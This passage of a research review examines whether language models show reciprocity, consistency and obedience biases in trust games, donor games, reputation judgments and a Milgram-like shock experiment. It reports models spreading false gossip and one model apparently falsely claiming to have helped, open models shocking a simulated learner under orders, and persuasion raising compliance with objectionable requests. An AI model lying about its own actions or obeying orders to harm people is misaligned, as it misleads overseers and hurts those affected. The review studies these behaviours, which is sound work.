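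Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) compared people with ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard in the trust game. They measured how strongly the share returned was linked to the share sent in a repeated game. People scored 0.32, and the models scored between 0.02 and 0.10. How much the models returned was only weakly related to how much the sender had trusted them, which is evidence against a strong reciprocity bias in these models, even if they were generous.

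Ou and colleagues also tested whether the models responded to the prospect of later rounds. The game lasted one round, six rounds, or until a die roll ended it. Only Claude played differently in one-shot and repeated games, and this difference disappeared when the die decided the ending. The evidence is weaker still for the receiver's role. Ou and colleagues describe a rise in what Claude returned, but Claude's first-round figures do not show one.

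A player who understood the value of a reputation should usually respond to the die as well. Suppose a sender keeps sending 6 as long as the receiver returns 9, and stops once the receiver keeps everything. By the same calculation as for a grim-trigger partner, returning 9 earns the receiver at least as much as keeping everything if δ, the chance of another round, is at least 0.5. If the game ended only on a roll of six, δ would be 5/6, and a receiver who always returned 9 could expect to keep 54 in total, compared with 18 for taking everything once. So Claude was probably responding more to the description of the game than to its incentives.

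Ou and colleagues used the web versions of all three models between November 2023 and January 2024, nearly three years ago, and Google has since replaced Bard with Gemini. We can learn little about current models from these results, but they are a good reason not to assume that a model which returns money is responding to the favour.

Xie and colleagues also studied receivers, in 16 repeated games between GPT-4 agents with different personas. They called the share returned stable if it changed by less than 10% from one round to the next. It was stable in 14 of the 16 games with GPT-4, but in only nine of 16 with GPT-3.5. They consider this stability human-like because people also tend to return more when they are sent more, except in the last round.

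A stable share means the receiver sends back more money when it gets more. But a fixed rule such as "return half" would have the same effect, and in every round but the last, a selfish receiver has a reason to keep the sender willing to send. The society simulation has the same problem. The amounts sent and returned both rose over seven rounds, but receivers had more money to return, so returns would have risen even at a constant share.

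### Newer models and gift exchange

Yan and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 as a receiver in single decisions, with investments from 0 to 8. Before each decision, they showed the model how much one earlier receiver had been given and had returned. They then tried to predict the model's return by combining this example with different assumptions about what receivers normally do.

The model's own expectations best predicted what it returned, with a correlation of 0.82. The average human return gave nearly the same correlation, as did a starting assumption that every share was equally likely (0.79). That assumption uses no information about GPT-4.1, so most of the fit must come from the example. GPT-4.1 seems to have been following what another receiver had done, which is closer to conformity than to repaying a favour. Yan and colleagues do not report how the share it returned changed with the amount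 it received.

Affonso's 25 models also played a one-shot trust game, a ten-round version and a gift-exchange game. In gift exchange, an employer sets a wage and a worker chooses how much effort to make. Effort lowers the worker's payoff and raises the employer's. If they interact only once, a selfish worker does the minimum whatever the wage, so the test of reciprocity is whether the worker repays a higher wage with more effort.

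Affonso summarises behaviour in the trust games with a trust index from 0 to 1. GPT-5 Nano had the lowest score (0.03) and Claude Opus 4.5 the highest (0.66). The average was 0.57 for Anthropic's models, 0.44 for Google's and 0.40 for OpenAI's. The order at the extremes is similar to that in the prisoner's dilemma, but the frontier models' individual scores are again based on few games.

The index also measures trust, and a trusting model does not necessarily reciprocate. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.59, above the average for Anthropic's models, although in the cooperation games it had cooperated more often after a defection than after cooperation. Affonso recorded how much receivers returned, but reports no separate results for those amounts or for effort in gift exchange. The round-by-round data are public, so other researchers could calculate both.

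A more direct test would ask the receiver in advance how much it would return for every amount it might get. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from over 2,000 people, includes these questions for a sender who starts with $5. Its summary measure is the average percentage returned, so any relation between the amount received and the percentage returned would show only in the separate answers.

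Researchers could ask a model about each amount in a fresh context, so that one answer doesn't influence the next. They could also add a control in which the players end up with the same amounts, such as 4 for the sender and 18 for the receiver, but a lottery decides the transfer instead of the sender. If the model returns 9 after a deliberate gift and 7 after the lottery, only the extra 2 can count as repaying the favour.

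## Helping those with a good reputation in the donor game

In each round of the donor game, one player, the donor, decides whether to pay a cost *c* so that another player, the recipient, gains a larger benefit *b*. Unlike the receiver in the trust game, the recipient cannot repay the donor, because the two never meet again. A donor can still gain from helping if other players hear about it and help the donor later.

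Much of the helping in this game is therefore strategic. A donor shows a reciprocity bias only if it helps recipients with a good record more often than those with a bad one when nobody will reward it for doing so.

### When a good reputation is worth its cost

Helping can last among self-interested players only if they are likely enough to know each other's records. The standard condition is *q* > *c*/*b*, where *q* is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's record. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) attributes this condition to the theorists Nowak and Sigmund.

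To see where it comes from, suppose that everyone else helps unless they know that the recipient has refused to help in the past. Over two rounds, one as donor and one as recipient, an agent that always helps earns *b* − *c*. An agent that never helps pays nothing, and it still receives *b* whenever the donor doesn't know its record, so it expects (1 − *q*)*b*. Helping is better when

*b* − *c* > (1 − *q*)*b*,

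which simplifies to *qb* > *c*, or *q* > *c*/*b*.

If the benefit is twice the cost (*b* = 2*c*), helping earns more than refusing only when donors know the recipient's record more than half the time (*q* > 50%). Suppose helping costs 5 and brings the recipient 10. An agent that always helps earns 5 over the two rounds. One that never helps earns 2 on average if *q* is 80%, but 7 if *q* is 30%.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee cooperation. The condition applies to image scoring, a rule that raises a player's reputation for every act of help and lowers it for every refusal. Players who help everyone can do as well as players who refuse bad recipients. If those who help everyone spread, too few players are left to punish those who never help. Image scoring also discourages punishment, because a donor who refuses a bad recipient loses reputation. Theorists have since identified eight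 rules, known as the leading eight, that can keep cooperation stable. Under all of them, a good donor who refuses a bad recipient keeps a good reputation.

### Strategies passed down through generations

Vallinder and Hughes tested whether groups of agents would develop such rules themselves. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds. The donor could give any share of its units, and the recipient received twice that amount, so *b* = 2*c*. From the second round on, the donor saw what share the recipient had given in the previous round. It also saw how the player who received that donation had behaved in the round before that, and so on for up to three rounds.

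Each agent wrote a strategy before playing. The six richest agents then went on to the next generation, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each run lasted ten generations, and the researchers did five runs for each of three models.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose average resources grew over the generations. In each model's best run, the average share donated rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, but fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. Vallinder and Hughes also compared randomly chosen strategies from the first and tenth generations. In these, Claude's opening donation rose from 40% to 62%, and GPT-4o's fell from 20% to 6%.

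Donors had some record of the recipient in every round but the first, so *q* was well above one half. GPT-4o's groups still ended up giving very little, so meeting the condition does not ensure that donors will give much.

Vallinder and Hughes conclude that Claude "reliably generates cooperative communities", but two of its five runs failed to. The first generation gave 44% and 47% on average in the failed runs, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the successful ones. The researchers suggest that a group needs a certain level of initial generosity to succeed. This is plausible, but with only five runs, the two least generous starts would be the two failures one time in ten even if initial generosity had no effect.

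Cooperation also depended on what donors knew about earlier partners. When the researchers showed only the recipient's own last donation, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and stopped growing among Gemini agents. The longer record may have helped donors distinguish a stingy recipient from one who had refused a stingy partner, or it may just have given them a better idea of how generous the whole group was.

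In another version, donors could pay *x* units to take 2*x* away from the recipient. This option raised Claude's average resources, lowered Gemini's substantially and made little difference to GPT-4o's. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, which destroyed a lot of wealth. Claude agents punished in only 0.06%, so the punishments can hardly explain their gain. The threat of punishment may have caused it, or it may be chance, since Claude's runs varied widely.

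None of this is evidence of a reciprocity bias. The prompt instructed the agents to finish with as many units as possible but didn't specify when the game would end, so they always had a reason to protect their reputations. Developers have also since replaced all three models.

### Agents that gossip

Vallinder and Hughes's software gave donors an accurate record, but in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* agents had to rely on what others wrote. Nine agents played a donor game in which helping cost the donor 1 and brought the recipient 5. After each decision, the recipient published a message about the donor in one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical). All agents could read the earlier messages before deciding whether to help. The prompt described the agents as self-interested, rational and far-sighted.

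The researchers also varied the discount factor, which is the present value of a point earned one round later. Agents alternate between the two roles, so a donor that helps gives up 1 point now and may receive 5 in the next round. With the usual discount factor of 0.99, those 5 points are worth 4.95 now. With a discount factor of 0.1, they are worth only 0.5, so helping is a loss. The threshold is again *c*/*b*, here 0.2, but it now applies to the discount factor rather than to how much donors know.

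The table shows how often donors helped, in percent. The prompt told the agents that the game would continue indefinitely, except where it announced 36 rounds.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, 36 rounds announced | Gossip, discount factor 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 99 | 96 | 100 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 54 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 0 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0 | 94 | 0 | 27 |
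| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 2 | 1 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 | 73 | 0 | 52 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0 | 69 | 0 | 4 |

Gossip increased helping in all eight models when the game had no announced end. Without gossip, a donor's choice could not affect how later partners treated that donor, and six of the models never helped.

The messages worked partly because the models had already learned what praise and criticism mean. When recipients could publish only a 0 or a 1, with no agreed meaning, o4-mini's rate of helping fell to 20%. It was 99% when the prompt explained that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning. Even with that explanation, Qwen3 helped only 36% of the time, compared with 69% when agents could write full messages.

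Some of the gossip was false. In one game, Qwen3 condemned a donor for defecting when the donor had just helped, and in another, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused. The researchers also added two agents that never helped, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the regular agents compared the gossip with their own experience and so still earned more than these two.

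In another test, donors could publish reports about themselves. DeepSeek's reasoning mode always helped and always reported truthfully. Llama 4 Maverick helped 15% of the time and told the truth 15% of the time, as we would expect if it always claimed to have helped.

### Helping with nothing to gain

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* marks lower cooperation as better in the games with gossip and 36 announced rounds, because backward induction implies that a selfish donor should refuse in every round when the end is known. In these games, GPT-4o mini helped 96% of the time and Llama 4 Maverick 54%.

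These figures do not show that the two models helped without a strategic reason. As in the prisoner's dilemma, helping in the early rounds can benefit the donor if some of the other agents will reward a good reputation anyway. The last round is the only one in which helping clearly can't benefit the donor, and each round had just one donor. A group that helped in the first 35 rounds and refused in the last would score 97%, slightly more than GPT-4o mini.

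The rates near zero are also hard to interpret. The prompts in the main experiments appear to have included advice to reason backwards from the last round when the length of the game was known. The reasoning models may have refused partly because they followed this advice.

The games with a discount factor of 0.1 are a better test, because helping there contradicts the goal in the prompt from the first round on. GPT-4o mini still helped every time. It also helped 36% of the time without gossip, and it cooperated 91% of the time in a version without gossip where both players chose at the same time. So it does seem to help when it has nothing to gain.

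But this looks more like generosity than reciprocity. With a discount factor of 0.1, no GPT-4o mini agent ever refused to help, so there were no defectors for the others to treat differently. Without gossip, a donor knew nothing about the recipient's record. It could remember whether other agents had helped it, and may sometimes have helped for that reason (upstream reciprocity), but we can't distinguish this from plain generosity using the overall rates.

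GPT-4o mini's generosity may also depend on the setting. The same researchers built a market in which sellers could make high-quality goods at a cost of 1 or low-quality goods for nothing. GPT-4o mini never chose high quality when buyers could not post reviews, and chose it only 13% of the time when they could. DeepSeek's reasoning mode went from 11% without reviews to 99% with them. Both the payoffs and the wording differ from those in the donor game. Donors chose between "cooperate" and "defect", while sellers chose between "H" and "L", and a model may be more inclined to choose an option called "cooperate".

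The clearest evidence that agents acted on reputation comes from games in which one agent always refused to help. The others helped it less as its refusals and the criticism of it accumulated. But these games were endless and had a high discount factor, so the agents may have refused in order to discourage exploitation. A test for bias would use a single final donation that no other agent will hear about, and would change only the recipient's record, as van Apeldoorn and Schram did with their website profiles.

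### Judging a donor and acting as one

An agent may criticize a defector in a message without acting on that judgment by refusing to help. DeepSeek's reasoning mode condemned repeated defection as harmful to the community in an endless game, but it defected every time in a game where the researchers had announced the number of rounds.

Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, studied only how models judge others. They gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of someone who helped or refused to help another person, and asked whether that donor deserved a good or bad reputation. Every model except Llama 2 7B generally approved of helping a person with a good reputation and disapproved of refusing. The models disagreed about how to judge donors who help or refuse to help someone with a bad reputation, a case for which theorists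 distinguish four norms.

| Norm | Helping a bad recipient is | Refusing a bad recipient is | Cooperation in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 0.96 |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 0.75 |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 0.51 |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 0.24 |

Stern judging is the only one of the four norms under which a donor must refuse a bad recipient in order to be judged good. The last column comes from a simulation in which 100 players copied successful strategies, everyone agreed on each player's reputation, and *b* = 5*c*. Most models' judgments fell between image scoring and simple standing, and newer versions were usually closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, and its norm produced the most cooperation.

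That advantage depended on players agreeing about each other's reputations. When each simulated player formed a private opinion of the others, cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's norm fell almost to zero. Players who disagree about who is bad also disagree about which refusals are justified, so bad reputations spread. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which was close to image scoring, produced only moderate cooperation, but cooperation fell much less when opinions were private.

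Pires and colleagues also told some models that their goal was to maximise cooperation. These models moved towards image scoring, although simple standing sustains more cooperation when reputations are public. No language model in this study chose whether to help anyone, so the results describe what might happen if people adopted the models' judgments.

### Judging in groups of three

In a group, one act can benefit people with good and bad reputations at once. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge such acts. In the game, each of three players either pays 1 into a shared pot or withholds it, and the pot grows by a fixed factor and is split equally. The 12 situations differed in the judged player's reputation, the number of co-players with a good reputation, and whether the judged player contributed.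 The researchers asked each model about every situation 50 times per prompt, calling the two acts X and Y.

With the basic prompt, which gave only the rules and the reputations, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding in almost every situation, much as image scoring would. A second prompt added the main features of the leading eight, and a third explained that the aim was to sustain cooperation and deter free riding, and that withholding could be an acceptable sanction.

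With either addition, both models approved less often of contributing alongside bad co-players and more often of withholding from them. The change was largest when both co-players were bad. When only one was bad, the models approved of a good player withholding in fewer than half of the runs.

That case matters most for keeping defectors out. Suppose a single defector enters a cooperative population and joins a group with two good players. Each good player then has one good co-player and one bad one. If they keep contributing, the defector shares the pot without contributing or facing any consequences. Wei and colleagues searched all 262,144 combinations of norms and strategies in their model and found that the most robust ones follow the rule "all good, help; one bad, halt". Neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently applied the second half of this rule, so cooperation based on their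 judgments would be vulnerable to defectors.

Wei and colleagues' results show that cooperation can be stable without the rule, although they call it necessary and sufficient. When the pot doubles, 656 combinations keep cooperation stable, and only 128 of them follow the rule. Those 128 are the only stable ones left when the pot grows by just 10%. The models' norms might therefore support some cooperation where contributing is very productive, but would be more likely to fail where it is barely worthwhile.

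The models' reluctance to approve of withholding also has a reasonable moral basis. Refusing to help a bad recipient in the donor game hurts only that recipient, but withholding from a mixed group also hurts the co-player who did nothing wrong. Neither model played the game, so we can't tell from their answers whether they would keep contributing alongside a defector and accept a lower payoff.

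## Whether a small agreement or a favour makes the next request easier

In the games covered so far, cooperating could often earn points in later rounds, but agreeing to a simple request usually brings no such gain. People who agree to a large request because they have already agreed to a small one may be showing a consistency bias, and those who agree because the person asking has done them a favour may be showing a reciprocity bias.

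### The human experiments

Freedman and Fraser (1966) introduced the foot-in-the-door technique of making a small request first so that people are more likely to agree to a large one. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study* describes both of their experiments. In one, a caller asked Californian housewives to answer questions about household soaps. Three days later, he asked them to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to count and classify their household products.

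| First call | Agreed to the visit |
|---|---|
| Request to answer questions, then the questions | 52.8% |
| Request to answer questions, but no questions | 33.3% |
| Description of the survey, no request | 27.8% |
| No first call | 22% |

These percentages include the women who refused the small request, about a third of those asked, none of whom later agreed to the visit. Among the women who answered the questions, the rate was therefore about 79%. Comparing that rate with the 22% for women who had no first call would be misleading, because people who agree to a small request may be more obliging to begin with. Counting everyone avoids this problem because the women were assigned to groups at random.

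With roughly 40 women in each group, the 31-point gap between the top and bottom rows has a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 51 points. The 11-point gap for women who only agreed to answer questions could easily be due to chance. Answering the questions seems to have made women more likely to accept the next request, but there is only weak evidence that agreeing to answer them was enough.

In the better-known experiment, researchers asked residents to put a large, badly lettered safe-driving sign in their front yards. Two weeks earlier, other researchers had asked some of these residents to display a small safe-driving sign, and 76% of that group agreed to the large one. So did 47% of those who had received a different small request, such as signing a petition, and under 20% of those who had received no earlier request.

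Later results are weaker. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020), in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, repeated one of the original experiments in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland. They add that meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, tend to find small effects, and that no study has matched the size of the original effect.

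Regan (1971) tested the effect of an unrequested favour. A student secretly working with the experimenter brought the subject a soft drink and later asked him to buy raffle tickets. Subjects who received the drink bought about twice as many tickets as those who did not. A free drink might simply improve someone's mood, so in another condition the experimenter provided it instead of the student. Regan also varied whether the student seemed pleasant. Subjects bought more tickets from the pleasant student, but according to *Behaviour Change* (2015), a student blog, that difference was not statistically significant.

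A related technique starts with a large request that most people refuse, then moves to a smaller one. The change looks like a concession, and people may feel they should make one in return. Researchers tested this on 410 people at the University of Cologne and got almost the same results as Cialdini and colleagues had 45 years earlier, according to SPSP's *Do social psychology findings persist over time*.

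### Electric shocks in small steps

Milgram's obedience experiment of 1963 combined a series of small steps with orders from an authority. An experimenter at Yale told 40 men to give a learner electric shocks for his mistakes. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes a panel of 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. All 40 men went up to 300 volts, and 26 (65%) went to 450. Each shock was only slightly stronger than the one before, so it was hard to refuse one without admitting that the last had been wrong too.

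Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, simulated Milgram's obedience experiment with an early GPT-3 model. Obedience declined over the 30 shock levels, dropping sharply at 300 volts, where the learner starts refusing to take part. They also wrote a new scenario about harmful obedience, because the model could have learned about Milgram's experiment from its training data.

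The most detailed version so far is by Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026), in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*. They tested 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The model played an assistant teacher called Alice, and simple scripts played the experimenter and the learner, Bob. Each trial went as follows:

1. The experimenter read out two words, and Bob repeated them in the right or the wrong order.
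2. After a mistake, the experimenter asked the model to press the next of 12 buttons. The model had to begin its reply with "PRESSED" or "REFUSE" and could add a comment.
3. If the model pressed the button, Bob reacted. He barely noticed the first two shocks, said "Ouch" at buttons 5 and 6, asked to stop at 9 and 10, and no longer responded after button 11.
4. If the model refused, the experimenter insisted, in stronger terms each time. After five such demands in a trial, the next refusal ended it.

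The researchers varied three things. They either kept the model's comments in its context or deleted them, leaving only the words "PRESSED" and "REFUSE". The experimenter's fifth demand was either Milgram's "You have no other choice, you must go on" or a threat to shut the model down. In half the conditions, the software entered "PRESSED" on the model's behalf for every odd-numbered button. Each model completed 30 trials in each of the eight conditions.

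| Model | Trials reaching the last button, out of 240 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2-24B-A2B | 230 | 96% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 202 | 84% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 183 | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74 | 31% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 5% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 7 | 3% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 3 | 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1 | 0.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0 | 0% |

In Pihlakas and Dagohoy's experiment, 800 of the 2,640 trials (30%) ended with the last button, and three models account for 615 of them. In the condition closest to Milgram's, with comments kept, no threat and no inserted presses, 65 of 330 trials (20%) ended that way, and the same three models account for 63. The paper's statement that most models "reached or approached the final shock level" is true of each model's most obedient trials.

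But few models refused to hurt Bob at all. Even Kimi reached button 5, 6 or 7 on average, by which time Bob was complaining of pain. MiniMax was the main exception, averaging between 0.5 and 3.

### Commitment to earlier presses

If earlier presses commit a model to later ones, inserting some presses should make it go further. With inserted presses, 35% of trials reached the last button, compared with 26% without them. But the software was making half of the decisions, so the model had six chances to refuse instead of twelve. A model with a 90% chance of pressing each button, whatever it did before, would press all twelve in 28% of trials and the six even-numbered ones in 53%. The whole increase could therefore have occurred even if earlier presses had no effect on later ones.

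MiniMax's results are harder to explain this way, and the presses inserted by the software evidently changed its behaviour. With comments kept and a shutdown threat, it first refused at button 1.5 on average without inserted presses and at 4.9 with them. If it had objected from the same button onwards in both cases, the inserted presses could have delayed its first refusal by at most one button. If it had refused at random, with the same chance each time, halving the number of decisions would only have doubled the average to about 3.

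That may still not be a consistency bias. Without inserted presses, MiniMax had to decide about button 1 before Bob's reactions had shown how strong the shocks were. With them, its first decision came after Bob had called the shock "barely perceptible", which is a fair reason to be less cautious. A better control would have another teacher press the odd-numbered buttons, so that Bob's reactions would be the same but the model would have no earlier presses of its own to be consistent with.

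The inserted presses also came without comments, and comments seem to reduce obedience. When the software deleted them, the share of trials reaching the last button rose from 25% to 36%. For DeepSeek-V3 it rose from 8 of 120 trials to 66. A model that can read its own earlier doubts may be more likely to act on them, so consistency could also make a model less obedient. But the comments may only have drawn attention to Bob's pain, in which case a note from somebody else might have the same effect.

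Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspect that models tend to continue whatever pattern of actions is in their context. They propose testing this by removing the earlier presses from the context, but have not done so. Without that test, we can't tell how many models would have pressed the last button if the experimenter had asked for it straight away.

### Obedience and overruled objections

Deference to authority is also a plausible explanation, but every trial had an experimenter giving orders, so there is nothing to compare it with. Models reached the last button in 31% of trials with the shutdown threat and 30% without it. This is weak evidence that models resist threats, because the threat was the fifth demand and a model that had refused fewer than five times never received it. In three of the eight conditions, Gemma never refused, so it was obeying ordinary instructions and the experimenter had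 no need to insist.

A model that refused and then pressed the button may have done so by chance rather than because the experimenter insisted, since a model's answers vary from run to run. If a model has an 80% chance of refusing each request, it will refuse six in a row only 26% of the time, so it will usually press the button at some point even if the insistence has no effect. To measure the effect of authority, the researchers would need a condition in which somebody repeats the request neutrally.

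Pihlakas and Dagohoy report that models complied while expressing distress, as Milgram's subjects did, but they have not counted how often. Their data do show that some models kept pressing buttons after first refusing, while others usually stopped. LFM2 stopped an average of three to four buttons after its first refusal, counting a trial that reached button 12 as stopping at 13. For gpt-oss-20B the gap was between one and four buttons, and in some trials it refused button 1 and later pressed button 12. Kimi, MiniMax and Qwen usually stopped at the first button they refused.

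The software may have failed to count some of the objections. It discarded any reply it could not classify and asked again, up to ten times, without keeping the discarded reply in the context. Between 32% and 62% of the two gpt-oss models' replies could not be classified. The researchers think most of these were refusals, but have not checked. The software may also have misread some of the replies it did classify. Unless a reply began with a recognised refusal, the software counted it as a press if it contained the word "pressed" anywhere, so "the button should not be pressed" would have counted as obedience.

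The models may also have recognised the experiment. Some of the experimenter's demands closely follow Milgram's wording, and any model that has learned about his study has probably also learned that nobody received a shock. Pressing the button would then be less troubling than it looks. Using an unfamiliar scenario, as Aher and colleagues suggest, would help with this problem.

### Earlier agreement within a conversation

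Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) studied 126,000 conversations with three reasoning models and matched controls in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. They found that earlier agreement to a related request raised compliance from 47% to 83%, and that a prior favour raised it from 24% to 31%.

An informal test by a forum author found that earlier answers had no effect on a different kind of compliance, making up an answer when told never to refuse a question. The author gave eight models that instruction and asked them about things that do not exist, such as the capital of an invented country. The models avoided making up an answer 53.7% of the time, compared with 54.3% when they had first answered three real questions correctly.

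With 637 answers in each condition, the difference of 0.6 points has a 95% interval of roughly −5 to 6. An effect of 30 points would have been obvious, but the test could easily have missed one of 3 or 4 points. The interval is probably too narrow, because the author put the same 90 questions to several models. The two scoring methods agreed only moderately. An agent running on Claude, one of the models tested, designed and ran the experiment.

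A larger problem is that answering a real question correctly is not a small version of inventing a fact, and might just as well commit a model to being accurate. In another condition, three real geography questions came before one about an invented place, and resistance rose to 72.2%. The null result is some evidence that merely answering an earlier question does not make a model more compliant, but it is barely relevant to whether agreeing to a smaller request of the same kind does.

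## Keeping or dropping an earlier answer

Factual questions allow a stricter test of consistency than button presses do, because Bayes' rule gives the amount by which advice should change a model's confidence in its answer. There is no exact standard for how much one button press should influence the next. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, used factual questions and found that models stuck too closely to their earlier answer when they could see it, but overreacted when another model contradicted it.

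### Asking the same question twice

The main experiment used Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, and 2,000 questions about the latitude of places around the world. Each trial had two steps:

1. Gemma chose between two latitudes, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for a place called Ban Pa Sak.
2. The researchers repeated the question, with Gemma's first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". They told Gemma that another model, with a stated accuracy, had picked the same option or the opposite one, or they replaced that model's answer with "xx" too. Gemma then gave a final answer.

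The stated accuracy had six levels, from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 100%. Combined with the two displays and three kinds of advice, these made 36 versions of each question, and Gemma answered all of them. The other model was fictional, and the researchers wrote its advice to fit each version.

Replacing one letter in the context completely removes Gemma's first answer, so the trials with a hidden answer serve as a matched control for those with a visible one. This design would not work with people, who usually remember what they have just answered.

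The researchers could also measure Gemma's confidence without asking about it, which might have influenced a person's later answer. Before a language model produces a word or letter, it gives every candidate a score called a logit. Kumaran and colleagues took the logits *x_a* and *x_b* for the letters "a" and "b" and calculated

confidence in a = exp(*x_a*/τ) / [exp(*x_a*/τ) + exp(*x_b*/τ)].

If τ is 1, the result is the model's actual chance of answering "a" rather than "b". Gemma often gave wrong answers a chance near 100%, so its chances were too extreme to use as confidence. The researchers set τ to 3.3, the value that best matched confidence to accuracy on 40,000 other questions. This turns a 99% chance of answering "a" into a confidence of 80%.

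### The effect of a visible answer

Gemma changed its first answer in 32.5% of trials when it could not see that answer and in 13.1% when it could. When it received advice against that answer, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%.

The trials without advice isolate the effect of seeing the earlier answer. In these trials, Gemma never changed an answer it could see, and the overall averages imply that it changed about 12% of those it could not see.

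Some of those changes were probably random, since a model with a 90% chance of answering "a" each time will give different answers 18% of the time when asked twice. Showing the model its earlier answer seems to do more than reduce this variation, because it also affected confidence, which is calculated from the answer probabilities and not from the letter the model happens to produce. Without advice, Gemma's confidence in its first choice rose by 0.21 on average when the choice was visible and hardly changed when it was hidden.

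Gemma had answered directly, with no reasoning that it could have since lost, and it had the same knowledge both times, so seeing the letter it had chosen gave it no new information about the latitude of Ban Pa Sak. The rise in confidence is therefore a choice-supportive bias.

### How far advice should move confidence

Suppose a model has confidence *p* in its answer, and an adviser who is right with probability *a* picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, the model's new confidence in its answer should be

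*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*].

Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The probability that the model is right and the adviser wrong is 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24. The probability of the reverse is 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14. The model should therefore keep its answer but lower its confidence to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63.

When Gemma could not see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule. In the example, confidence should fall by 0.17 but instead falls 2.58 times as far, to about 0.37, so the model favours the other option and will usually switch.

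Supporting advice had nearly the right effect, moving confidence 1.095 times as far as it should have. Agreement from the same adviser should raise confidence from 0.80 to 0.90, and a shift 1.095 times as large would raise it to 0.91.

The overreaction also shows in Gemma's switching points, the confidence levels below which it dropped its answer. An ideal reasoner switches only if the adviser is more likely to be right, so its switching point should equal the adviser's accuracy. Gemma's were much higher.

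| Adviser's stated accuracy | A Bayesian switches below a confidence of | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Gemma usually dropped an answer in which it had 70% confidence when an adviser who was right half the time disagreed. It did this even though such an adviser provides no information on a two-option question and the prompt stated that 50% was chance.

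The figure of 2.58 is an average, and the excess cannot have been the same for all advice. Contrary advice that is 100% accurate should reduce confidence to zero, so a model cannot overreact to it. The excess was probably larger than average for weak advice. A confidence of 0.95 should fall to 0.89 after contrary advice that is 70% accurate, and a fall 2.58 times as large would still leave it at 0.80. Yet Gemma switched about half the time when its confidence started at 0.95.

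### Stubborn and easily swayed

Gemma overreacted to opposing advice even when its first answer was visible. After subtracting the boost from seeing that answer, Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence moved 2.0 times as far as it should. In the worked example, this would lower confidence from 0.80 to 0.46, and the boost of 0.21 would then raise it to 0.67. Because the two errors nearly cancel out, the model would keep its answer and end up close to the correct confidence of 0.63.

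The table shows average final confidence in the first answer minus the confidence that Bayes' rule prescribes. Positive numbers mean that the model was too sure of its first answer.

| Advice and display | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice, answer hidden | 0.001 | −0.079 | −0.154 |
| No advice, answer visible | 0.210 | 0.144 | 0.136 |
| Opposing advice, answer hidden | −0.300 | −0.338 | −0.312 |
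| Opposing advice, answer visible | 0.086 | 0.007 | −0.250 |

A developer who hid Gemma's earlier answers to make it less stubborn would make it worse at handling criticism, because its choice-supportive bias offsets much of its oversensitivity to disagreement.

In GPT-4o, the two errors did not cancel out. Without advice, the model changed 35.2% of its hidden answers but only 0.7% of its visible ones. Under opposing advice, it changed 87.9% of hidden answers and 83.8% of visible ones. The same model could therefore seem very stubborn when a user asked it to look again, but too easily swayed when the user named a different answer.

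OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview behaved more like Gemma. After opposing advice, it changed its answer 81.8% of the time when that answer was hidden and 36.2% of the time when it was visible. The researchers could not measure its confidence because OpenAI does not provide its logits. A small DeepSeek model changed its answer more often after supporting advice (47.2%) than after opposing advice (33.7%). It evidently could not use the advice, so its results provide little evidence about either bias.

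Kumaran and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to Gemma's answers on four-option trivia questions, with Gemma's initial confidence, the advice and whether the first answer was visible as inputs. The fitted model predicted Gemma's behaviour on multiple-choice maths problems well, so the pattern is not limited to questions about latitude. However, all of these are exam-style questions with a few fixed options, and the language models tested date from 2024 and 2025.

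### Copying, context and authorship

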